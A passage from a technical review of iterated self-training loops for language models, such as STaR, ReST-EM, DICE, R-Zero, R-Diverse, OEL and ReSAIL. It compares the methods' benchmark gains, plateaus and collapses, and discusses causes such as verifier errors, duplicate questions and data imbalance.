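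The 7B model's coverage also shrank. From round to round, pass@k rose when k was small and fell when k was large, on both GSM8K and MATH. Song and colleagues suspected that the model rejects correct answers that it rarely gives, and so converges on a wrong answer for some questions. When they replaced the model's own checks with the true answers, pass@k at large k no longer fell. It fell again when they used the 72B model as the verifier, because even a verifier ten times the model's size approved enough wrong answers to reduce the 7B model's coverage. The experiment used one small model on an easy test, so it does not rule out a loss of coverage in longer loops with an exact verifier.

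Song and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In a loop, the generator gets stronger every round, so an unchanged verifier becomes less useful.

Combining different checks also helps, though the benefit can be small. For the 7B model, keeping only answers that passed both the multiple-choice and the written check raised the gap from 7.5 to 9.0 points. For the 14B model, the multiple-choice check did harm at the same threshold, and adding the written check only reduced that harm from 6.1 to 5.7 points.

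#### Tasks where self-checking has nothing to offer

Before any self-training, Qwen-2 72B answered 41 percent of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and having it filter its own answers changed that by less than half a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in its original training or did not, and that rereading its answer does not help it determine which.

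Sudoku ought to be the opposite case, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 9 percent of them unaided and 26 percent after filtering, a far larger gain than any on mathematics. But the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Among the other models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 gained 5.5 points and Llama-3 lost almost one. Song and colleagues guess that most models' training data contained plenty of checked mathematics and very little checked sudoku.

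Even if checking is easier in principle, the particular model has to be able to do it, and whether it can seems hard to predict from the task alone. The loop was not repeated on sudoku, so we don't know how long a 17-point gap would last.

### Training on the model's own preferences

Requests for advice or creative writing have no answer key, so a loop needs another way to rank the answers. A self-rewarding language model grades its own answers, and training then favours the highest-graded answers over the lowest-graded. Song and colleagues note that earlier experiments of this type also levelled off after two or three rounds, but they did not separate the gap from the effects of training.

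Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a way to rank answers without asking the model for grades. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has had one round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The change in an answer's probability then serves as a reward:

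reward = β · log(probability now / probability before the last round of training),

where β is a constant. In each round, the model writes several answers to a request, and the one with the highest reward becomes the preferred half of a new training pair. The one with the lowest becomes the rejected half.

Suppose the first round doubled the probability of answer A relative to answer B. A's reward is then β log 2 higher than B's. If each later round of DPO fits the latest reward difference exactly, the ratio doubles again every time. In this idealised case, the model learns no new preferences, and each round only strengthens the original ones. Each answer has a fixed multiplier, like the pass rate q in the earlier table, so the same early gain and later reversal are possible. The real procedure is less regular because it uses only the best and worst of a few answers and fits them imperfectly.

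Any bias in the original preferences, such as a preference for longer answers, should therefore compound. In the first round of DICE, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtract a small penalty per character from the reward, chosen to bring the average difference close to zero (it came to −21 characters). They also mix some of the original preference pairs into every round, because the reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Reference data similarly kept Ferbach and colleagues' image generators from drifting too far.

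With both corrections, DICE raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for a 7B model and 9.4 points for an 8B model. In this test, a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The gains are substantial and came from data the model wrote itself, but the loop also started with and kept using preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. The language model that judges the test may favour some of the same kinds of answers as those labels do.

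### Loops that also write their own questions

A model trained on a fixed set of questions eventually learns what it can from them. In R-Zero, which Wang and colleagues monitored for 15 rounds in the experiment described earlier, the model also writes new questions. Two copies of a base model take turns, one writing questions and the other answering each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The question-writer's reward is highest when about half of the attempts agree, since such questions are neither trivial nor hopeless, and is reduced for questions that repeat the wording of others in the same batch.

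Majority voting is least reliable on these questions. If the model gives the right answer 35 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote with enough attempts, and training makes the right one rarer. Agreement of 45 percent is also close to the level at which the question-writer gets its highest reward, so training pushes the question-writer to produce questions like these along with useful ones.

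In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and compared it with their modified version. The table shows the average score on seven mathematics tests.

| Loop | Base model | Before training | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse | Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

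By round 5, the smaller R-Zero model had lost nearly everything it had gained. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to repeated questions that R-Zero's repetition penalty does not catch. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the question-writer can return to topics from earlier rounds. It also compares only their wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from the same puzzle about cars and wheels. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to an earlier one, the share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent over the run, even as the repetition penalty fell.

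R-Diverse makes two main changes. It keeps a memory of all earlier questions and penalises a new question that is too similar to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. It also compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. A separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model measures how similar the programs are. Old questions make up 30 percent of the answerer's training data, to prevent forgetting. The share of duplicates then fell from 59 to 53 percent. The 4B model's average was 52.6 with both changes, 49.6 without the memory, and 50.5 without the comparison of methods, so either change on its own seems to prevent most of the collapse.

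R-Diverse still labels its questions by majority vote, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main cause of R-Zero's decline, at least in the first five rounds.

R-Diverse's scores rose in every round, but the gains shrank. The 4B model improved by 2.7 points per round in the first three rounds and by 1.0 per round in the last two. For the 8B model, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5. The late gains also depend heavily on small tests: more than half of the 4B model's improvement after round 3 came from two sets of 30 AIME competition problems. On one of these sets, the 8B model's score fell from 17.7 to 12.2 over the same rounds. I think this is good evidence that R-Diverse avoids the collapse, but weaker evidence that it would still be improving at round ten.

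Several teams found that R-Zero's performance rises and then falls. With the 4B model, it peaked at round 4 for Wang and colleagues, round 3 for Li and colleagues, and round 2 for Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) in *J-Zero*. The exact round evidently depends on details of the set-up. These teams were all presenting a remedy or a warning signal for the collapse, so they had little reason to tune R-Zero to last longer, but their agreement that it rises and then falls is still fairly convincing. The evidence for R-Diverse's steady rise comes from its developers' own runs. Chu and colleagues cite R-Diverse but do not include it in their comparison.

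#### Adding a little human data

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with R-Zero's developers, reports a related problem in the team's own runs. The variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by the number of distinct word pairs, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It recovered only because the questions became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues again attribute mainly to their length. The questions therefore appeared varied and difficult without requiring better reasoning.

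Their remedy, R-Few, shows the question-writer up to five human-written examples at a time and adds human questions to the answerer's training data. The examples come from a random 1 or 5 percent of a collection of 232,000 questions, or about 2,300 or 11,600. Question length and variety then stayed stable over roughly ten rounds. On nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, the 8B model averaged 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with 1 percent of the human data and 56.7 with 5 percent. A model trained on the whole collection by a different method averaged 56.0. Yu and colleagues say R-Few delays the plateau, which seems accurate, because the small amount of outside data kept the questions sensible but did not give the loop an unlimited supply of things to learn.

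#### Training the judge as well

J-Zero replaces majority voting with a separate judge and trains the question-writer, the answerer and the judge in turn. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which Chu and colleagues assume in advance which answer is better, so its own scores don't affect the labels. In one kind of pair, the answerer's response counts as better than the question-writer's, because only the answerer has been trained to answer. In the other, the question-writer splits a task into parts, the answerer solves each part, and the question-writer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the answerer wrote in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues take this second idea directly from iterated amplification.

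J-Zero, starting from Qwen3-4B, improved through all ten rounds tested. Its average score rose by 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and by 11.2 on open-ended writing tasks. With a frozen judge, progress was similar for three rounds and then stopped, finishing 1.7 points behind on the checkable tests and 4.4 behind on the writing tasks. This would be expected if the answerer had learned everything it could learn from the frozen judge. The gap was larger on the writing tasks, where only the judge defines a good answer.

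The assumption that splitting a task gives better answers was wrong at first. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the pairs, it preferred the combined answer only 21 percent of the time in round 1. This rose to more than half the time from round 4 onwards, and later to 70 to 80 percent. In the first three rounds, more than half of these training pairs therefore probably had the worse answer marked as the better one. The other kind of pair was reliable from the start, at 88 percent, which may be why the early mistakes did little lasting damage. Its reliability fell to about 66 percent as the questions became harder.

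J-Zero relies on outside preference data, despite the claim of self-evolution "from Zero Data" in its full title. Its judge begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B reward model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preferences. With this judge frozen, the answerer improved for about three rounds, and updating the judge extended that progress. The experiment does not show that a judge built from the same base model as the answerer would have done as well. Chu and colleagues also used the test scores to decide when to stop each method, which slightly inflates the results for all of them.

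### Agents that learn from their own notes

The loops described so far mostly select among answers that the model can already give. Another family of methods uses amplification and distillation in the most literal sense. These methods give the model extra information that helps it act better, then train it to act the same way without that information.

Online experiential learning (OEL) is one such method. An agent first attempts a series of tasks, and a copy of the model writes notes on what happened. A helped copy, the teacher, then reads the notes and predicts what to do at each step. The unhelped copy, the student, learns to make the same predictions without the notes. In the next round, the student collects new attempts, writes new notes and becomes the teacher. If h is the history of a task so far and c the notes, training reduces

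D(new model given h ‖ old model given h and c),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. SDPO, a closely related method, uses the same objective with other sources of help, such as feedback on a failed attempt.

The notes contain information from outside the model because they are based on how the environment responded to the agent's actions, including whether the attempt succeeded. The training uses no answer key or reward function, but these loops give the model more to learn from than grading its own mathematics would.

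#### How performance falls

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, tested both methods for three rounds on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on TextCraft, a crafting game. In their version, the notes summarize the same attempt that the teacher is reviewing, and SDPO learns from attempts collected in advance. The table shows how often the agent completed unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks without help. ReSAIL is their proposed remedy.

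| Method | Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | Qwen3-4B | 39.6% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | Qwen3-4B | 39.6% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| SDPO | Qwen3-4B | 39.6% | 44.8% | 50.5% | 44.3% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | Qwen3-4B | 39.6% | 56.5% | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| OEL | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
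| SDPO | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |

Every method helped in the first round. By the third, the 8B model with plain OEL scored almost 16 points lower than before any training. The larger model fell further than the smaller one, despite having a few billion more parameters.

The teacher also got worse. Jin and colleagues gave the model from each round the same 128 tasks and the same notes, and its success declined over the rounds under both OEL and SDPO. They suggest that this happens because the training objective constrains only what the new model does without notes. The teacher and student share the same parameters, so training the student can damage its ability to use notes, and that student becomes the next teacher.

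They give exact figures for a variant of OEL that includes part of their remedy. With notes, its success rate fell from 61.5 percent after round 1 to 44.8 percent after round 3. Without notes, it fell from 60.4 to 45.6 percent. The notes added only about one point after round 1, and success then declined both with and without them. This decline suggests that the training itself was doing harm, since a teacher that had merely run out of useful advice would produce a plateau. However, the notes in this test came from separate attempts at the tasks and may have been less useful than the ones the teacher reads during training.

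#### What the remedy restores

ReSAIL has two main parts. The first trains the student only on the 5 percent of steps where the notes change the teacher's predictions the most, and gives equal weight to every attempt that contains such steps. The second adds a penalty to the objective,

λ · D(new model given h and c ‖ old model given h and c),

which discourages changes in how the model behaves with notes. The constant λ sets its strength, and 0.5 worked best.

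The two parts help at different times. For the 4B model with OEL, selecting steps alone raised success in round 1 from 47 to 61 percent, but by round 3 success had fallen to 38 percent, no better than with plain OEL. With the penalty alone, success changed little at first and then rose slowly, from 49 to 54 percent. With the full method, success without notes reached 67 percent in round 3, and success with notes, which had previously fallen, rose from 59 to 70 percent.

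Another comparison by Jin and colleagues makes this apparently strong support for the idea that the loop fails because its teacher deteriorates less clear. They also tried a penalty that preserves the model's behaviour without notes. In round 3, the agent on its own completed 65.9 percent of the unfamiliar tasks with this penalty, 67.2 percent with the penalty designed to protect the teacher, and 45.6 percent with neither. The no-notes penalty gave almost all of the benefit, even though the teacher was clearly weaker under it (62 percent with notes, against 70). Perhaps both penalties work mainly by stopping the model from changing too much in one round. Protecting the teacher may matter more in later rounds, but three rounds are too few to tell.

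The remedy also doesn't always produce large gains. On TextCraft, plain OEL reduced the 4B model's score from 61 to 44 percent. ReSAIL prevented that collapse, but raised the score only to 63 percent after one round and 64 after three. The 8B model improved more, from 64 to 74 percent.

#### Why the same method worked elsewhere

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested OEL on two small puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without telling the model the rules. They reported that success rose steadily over successive rounds in both games. In Frozen Lake, a 1.7B model's responses had shrunk to about 70 percent of their original length by the third round. Within a round, adding more notes helped only until they filled too much of the model's context. Training on the notes removed that limit, and the student did better than its teacher.

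The difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Each of these games has a few rules, and a note such as "avoid the holes" is useful on every map, while household tasks vary more. The notes also differed. Dong and colleagues collected lessons from 15 to 50 attempts and applied them to other attempts, whereas Jin and colleagues paired each attempt with its own summary, which can include details that are useless elsewhere.

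An experiment on web-search agents supports the second explanation. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared notes about particular attempts with notes on general principles, both written mostly by DeepSeek-V4, a stronger outside model. In a sample of the notes about particular attempts, 94 percent contained names or phrases specific to one question, and 74 percent contained web addresses. Agents that learned from these notes improved in round 1 and then fell below their starting level. The gains from general principles lasted longer, although those agents could still decline in later rounds.

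The timing of the notes also matters. A teacher that reads the full set at every step sees advice about how to finish a search while it should still be searching. After three rounds of training this way, the agent answered without searching for evidence in 64 percent of cases, compared with zero when a selector supplied only the notes relevant to the current step. The agents that had learned from the full set also became worse at using notes, the same deterioration of the teacher that Jin and colleagues observed in a different setting.

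Studies differ on whose attempts the student should learn from. In OEL, the teacher comments on the student's own attempts. Dong and colleagues found that this preserves the model's other abilities better than training on the teacher's attempts. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that it gives strong results in one round but that the results do not last, because a teacher that steps into a failing attempt can only make local corrections and never shows a good attempt from the beginning. In their experiments, learning from the teacher's complete, successful attempts was more stable over several rounds. The two findings are compatible, since the first is about forgetting other abilities and the second is about whether improvements last. But learning from the teacher's attempts requires the teacher to act in the environment again, and Jin and colleagues designed ReSAIL for cases where that is impossible.

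## Experiments that filter answers with an answer key

When the filter compares final answers with a correct key, every answer it keeps is right, so a plateau can't come from the filter keeping wrong answers. The filtered score is therefore 100 percent on training problems that the model solves at least once. If the loop still stalls, either the model never solves some training problems, or training on the kept answers has stopped helping with new problems. Most such loops have slowed within two to five rounds, and both causes seem to contribute.

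### The STaR and ReST-EM loops

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model attempted each training question once per round. In a step they call rationalization, it was given the answer as a hint and reasoned towards it. They then left the hint out of the training text, as if the model had solved the problem alone.

ReST-EM, a method from Singh and colleagues, drops the hints and relies on many attempts. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a coding dataset. On APPS, the model writes 64 programs per problem, and software tests check each one. As in STaR, each round restarts from the original model. Training then continues until the score on a separate validation set stops improving.

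"EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between weighting samples by their success and fitting a model to the weighted samples. If each fit is exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never falls from one round to the next. This guarantee covers only the training problems.

### Where training and test scores part

In ReST-EM, training scores rose by about the same amount each round, but test scores did not rise as steadily. On MATH, most of the test gain came in the first round. The largest model reached 41 percent after the second round and 41.9 percent after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered both the test score and the HumanEval score. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

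Repeating the loop on MATH still worked better than sampling more at the start. A single round with three times as many samples scored 40.3 percent, 1.6 points below three ordinary rounds. Differences this small may be partly luck. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000. Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure the variation.

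STaR shows a similar gap between training and test accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-J's test accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.1 percent over 36 rounds without hints, but by then the model solved 25 percent of its training problems. Restarting each round from the original model should limit memorisation, but by round 30 training had grown to 7,912 steps per round, on fewer than 2,000 solved problems. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was almost the same on training questions (70 percent) and new questions (69 percent).

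*Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes an AI agent that repeatedly fine-tunes small language models, reports that performance typically improves for two to four iterations and then declines as the model overfits to increasingly narrow data. However, an early decline does not always mean that further iterations won't help. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score on the ARC science questions fell from 91.7 percent to 87.8 after the first training run and later recovered to 93.3.

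### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three problems, which it solves 90, 50 and 5 percent of the time. On average, 9, 5 and 0.5 correct answers pass the filter. The hardest problem is a third of the problem set but only 3 percent of the training data, and it has a 60 percent chance of contributing nothing.

If training then raises the success rates on the first two problems to 97 and 70 percent and leaves the third at 5, the next round yields 9.7, 7 and 0.5 answers. The hard problem's share of the answers falls from 3.4 to 2.9 percent, although the model is no worse at solving it.

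Real problem sets can be about this uneven. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40 percent of the problems in the DeepMath dataset and almost always failed 18 percent.

The imbalance depends heavily on the rule for keeping answers, as the expected shares for the same three problems show:

| Rule | 90% problem | 50% problem | 5% problem |
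|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 62% | 34% | 3% |
| Keep at most four per problem | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Keep one per problem | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Keep all, but make 2, 10 and 100 attempts | 15% | 42% | 42% |

The third rule matches a formula in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026), which weights each question in the training data in proportion to its pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The last rule uses the example attempt counts that *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives for three difficulty levels. It balances the data well but needs 112 attempts instead of 30.

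#### Filling in the missing problems

In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024), Ding, Xi and colleagues tested whether the missing problems cause the plateau. They ran the loop on GSM8K with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With enough attempts per problem, the models improved most in the first round and stopped improving after the third. With only one or two attempts, three of the models fell below the level they had reached by training on human-written solutions.

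They then added a human-written solution for every problem the model had failed, and scores rose for every model and number of attempts. This is good evidence that the missing problems matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the imbalance, because the added solutions also contained methods the model may not have known.

#### Five rounds with a vision-language model

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, tracked the difficulty of the problems whose answers were kept. They ran five rounds on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, using about 8,000 mathematics problems with pictures. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. Of the kept answers, 51.1 percent were for problems at the easiest level, and almost none were for the hardest. Problems the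 model always solved made up a growing share of the data from round to round.

The answers to hard problems also got shorter. At the hardest level, average length fell by 56.5 percent over the five rounds, to 136 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Hard problems had the longest answers in round 1 and the shortest in round 5, while answers to easy problems stayed about the same length. Some of the kept answers had fewer than ten tokens and gave no reasoning.

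Making more attempts per problem helped only at first. After the first round, the model with 16 attempts was 3.89 points ahead of the model with 4, but after the fifth it was 0.39 points behind.

Guo and colleagues tried four remedies. The first keeps at most four answers per problem. The second repeats the answers to harder problems until each solved problem appears equally often. The third makes extra attempts at problems in proportion to how often the model failed them. For problems with few correct answers, the fourth restarts the model from intermediate steps of a correct solution. The table gives average scores on three tests after five rounds, for Qwen2-VL-7B and a second model, InternVL2.5-4B.

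| Remedy | Qwen, 8 attempts | Qwen, 16 attempts | InternVL, 8 attempts | InternVL, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 31.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Plain loop | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| At most four answers | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Repeated answers | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Extra attempts | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Restarts from partial solutions | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

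The best remedy in each column adds 1.8 to 2.6 points, while the plain loop adds 7 to 10. Guo and colleagues report an average gain of 3.86 points, which matches the gain from the best remedy in each column on the one test drawn from the same collection as the training problems.

Balance also doesn't predict the scores very well. For Qwen with 16 attempts, repeating answers cut the easiest level's share from 51 to 25 percent and raised the hardest level's from 1.5 to 6.6 percent. Restarting from partial solutions changed the shares less but scored 1.7 points higher, perhaps because it produced new answers instead of copies. When Guo and colleagues removed every problem that the model always solved, the average score was slightly below the plain loop's, so the easy answers still helped somewhat.

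Other methods adjust the loop while it runs. *AdaSTaR* (2025) adaptively chooses which problems to train on. *B-STaR* (2024) measures how varied and how good the model's answers are on a small set of problems, and resets the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold every round.

### HSIR and five rounds of medical questions

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared STaR and ReST-EM with their own rebalanced loop, HSIR. Most of their tests used GSM8K and MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model first trained on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and then ran the loop on the remaining questions, for which it had only an answer key. Even the strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed more than 500 training questions in all ten attempts.

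HSIR tries to get training data out of failed attempts. It searches each one for a point where the model gave the right answer before switching to another, cuts the reasoning there, and prompts the model for a final answer up to five times. Any correct results go into the training set. A second step uses the model's internal activations to detect and remove repetitive solutions.

| Loop | Test | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
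|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | MedQA, 1.5B model | 38.1% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| ReST-EM | MedQA, 1.5B model | 38.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| HSIR | MedQA, 1.5B model | 38.1% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| STaR | Average, three models, both tests | 62.5% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| ReST-EM | Average, three models, both tests | 62.5% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| HSIR | Average, three models, both tests | 62.5% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

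Zhong and colleagues extended the runs to five rounds for the 1.5B model on MedQA. Performance rose and then fell with STaR and ReST-EM, while HSIR kept improving, but by less each round. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the older methods overfit to easy questions, and that HSIR's shrinking gains indicate an upper bound for this kind of training.

The first three rounds are weaker evidence that rebalancing changes the shape of the curve. On average, ReST-EM gained 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points, and HSIR gained 6.7, 1.5 and 0.7. HSIR gained more in the first round and then slowed at least as quickly. The evidence that it avoids the later decline comes from two more rounds of one small model on one test, where one point is about 13 questions.

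Recovering answers from failed attempts seems to matter more than removing repetitive solutions. In the first round on MedQA, the 1.5B model scored 41.6 percent with ReST-EM. Recovering answers alone raised the score to 44.5 percent, and removing repetitive solutions alone raised it to 42.7 percent.

The most serious reversal in these experiments was in a skill the loop did not train. Zhong and colleagues also ran IRPO, a loop that trains the model to prefer its correct answers over its incorrect ones. Over three rounds of training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's score on that dataset stayed between 91.4 and 92.0 percent, while its accuracy on MedQA fell from 52.6 to 48.4 and then 41.3 percent. A version of IRPO that used HSIR's data stayed at about 53.5 percent on MedQA.

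They also tried replacing the answer key with a majority vote among the model's own answers. After one round, the average was 66.3 percent instead of 67.2 for ReST-EM, and 68.6 instead of 69.2 for HSIR, so the answer key added less than a point. They did not compare the two methods in later rounds, when wrong labels could accumulate.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer key checks only the final answer. If a model guesses correctly, or makes two mistakes that cancel out, the faulty reasoning enters the training set along with the right answer. A proof checker would reject that reasoning because it examines every step.

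Lucky guesses are especially likely to pass an answer-key filter when the questions are multiple-choice. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or picks an option at random. If it scores 38.1 percent, as the 1.5B model initially did on MedQA, it knows 17.5 percent of the answers and guesses another 20.6 percent correctly. More than half of the answers that pass the filter would then be lucky guesses. At 62.5 percent, where the 7B model started, the share would be 20 percent. These figures are rough because real models can often rule out some options.

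Lucky guesses are much rarer on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, than on MedQA. This may partly explain why three rounds of STaR raised the 1.5B model by 8 points on GSM8K and by less than half a point on MedQA. But lucky guesses also pass ReST-EM's filter, and ReST-EM still gained 7 points on MedQA, so lucky guesses cannot be the whole explanation.

HSIR's method of recovering answers may add more correct answers that the reasoning doesn't support. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the model writes "perhaps the answer is D" before choosing C. The correct answer is D, so HSIR removes the text after that remark and keeps the rest, although the reasoning up to that point has not established D. For about 70 percent of the questions that the models failed in every attempt, at least one attempt contained such a passage. Training on these answers raised test accuracy, but MedQA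 scores only the chosen option and can't show whether the reasoning improved.

More varied sampling can have the same effect. Zelikman and colleagues found that a higher temperature produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and that the resulting models were worse. On addition problems, the written steps gradually became meaningless. Singh and colleagues sampled at a similar temperature with good results, possibly because PaLM 2 is a much stronger model than GPT-J. The filter doesn't always damage the reasoning. In a small test, 20 crowdworkers more often ranked the STaR model's reasoning above the original model's than below it, on questions that both models had answered correctly.

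#### Showing the model the answer

Rationalization lets the model learn from problems it cannot solve, but it can also produce reasoning that merely justifies a known answer. It raised STaR's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On GSM8K, it supplied training text for only another 0.5 percent of problems and raised accuracy from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. Singh and colleagues left it out because in their early experiments it produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

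In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a way to give hints that the model could learn from. They began with Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning had stopped improving it, and collected 197 problems that it failed to solve in 64 attempts. The model compares one of its failed attempts with a reference solution and writes a hint about the mistake, without stating the answer. It then resumes the attempt from a point where the hint would strongly change what it writes next. From there, it can choose only tokens that it would give a probability above 2 percent without the hint. If the new attempt fails, the process repeats, up to four times.

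The restriction lowered the share of correct attempts in the first pass from 68.6 percent, when the model could follow the hint freely, to 5.7 percent. But the unrestricted solutions contained an average of 25 phrases that revealed the use of a hint, compared with 0.02 in the restricted solutions. Over all passes, the restricted method produced correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on these solutions and then resumed reinforcement learning. The table compares the results with those from continuing reinforcement learning alone and from training on solutions the model wrote when given the reference solution. Scores are averages over three mathematics competitions.

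| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Continued reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 52.2% |
| Reference solution shown | 62.0% | 47.7% |
| Restricted hints | 66.8% | 57.4% |

Each figure is the highest score during training, on fairly small tests, so the exact values are somewhat too high. The differences are still large and favour the restricted hints in both models. With full access to the solutions, the 8B model answered all 197 problems correctly, but training on those answers brought almost no benefit and made the smaller model worse. A correct solution seems useful for training only if the model could plausibly have written it without help.

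### Design choices that change the curve

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, separated the effect of repetition from the effect of a growing dataset. In each round, the model writes ten solutions to every training problem, and a random 2,000 correct ones, no more than one per problem, become the training set. They replace the previous round's data completely, and training continues from the latest model. These are the results on 500 GSM8K questions:

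| Model | Measure | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | pass@1 | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | pass@20 | 76.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | pass@1 | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | – |

The second round added 3.5 points for the smaller model without a larger dataset, so repetition itself can help. The gains then shrank to 0.9 and 0.7 points, or about four questions each. They shrank even though each problem supplied at most one answer, which prevented easy problems from crowding out hard ones by supplying more answers, so that imbalance can be only part of the cause. The plateau also came well before the model had run out of problems it could sometimes solve, with pass@1 still 26 points below pass@20.

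Some of the first gain did not depend on the answer key. Training on 2,000 unfiltered solutions raised pass@1 to 45.1 percent, a gain of about 3 of the 10.6 points. The scoring required an exact match in format, which may explain this part of the gain. But pass@20 fell to 71.6 percent without the filter.

Costello and colleagues also used programming problems from CodeContests, where the 2B model's score rose from 0.90 to 1.14 percent in four rounds, a gain of about a third of a problem on a set of 140.

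**Restarting or continuing.** Singh and colleagues used one PaLM 2 model to compare restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest one. Performance on APPS was similar, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval, which was not part of the training. IRPO continues from the latest model, and its accuracy on MedQA collapsed. The version with HSIR's data also continues from the latest model but did not collapse, so better data can reduce the risk of continuing.

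**Replacing or accumulating data.** Guo and colleagues pooled eight attempts per problem from each of five rounds and trained InternVL2.5-4B once on the correct ones. The average score was 49.7, compared with 48.1 when all 40 attempts came from the original model and 48.3 for the ordinary loop, which trains only on the latest round. Models from different rounds apparently produce more varied solutions than one model sampled many times. Pooling scored 5.9 points higher than sampling only the original model on the test closest to the training data, but 1.7 points lower on another.

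In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, ReST-EM made ten attempts per question instead of STaR's one, and beat it by about 5 points after three rounds. More data isn't always better, though. In a single round with Gemma-2-2B, Costello and colleagues' score rose from 50.6 percent with 1,000 examples to 52.5 with 2,000 and 54.8 with 4,000, then fell to 51.6 with 6,000.

### When a problem set runs out of lessons

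All these loops reuse the same problems in every round. For about a third of the 7,500 MATH problems, ReST-EM had no correct solution to train on. Problems that the model always solves also contribute little, because the filter has nothing to remove. As the model reaches that point on more problems, the loop has less to learn from, even with a perfect answer key and balanced data.

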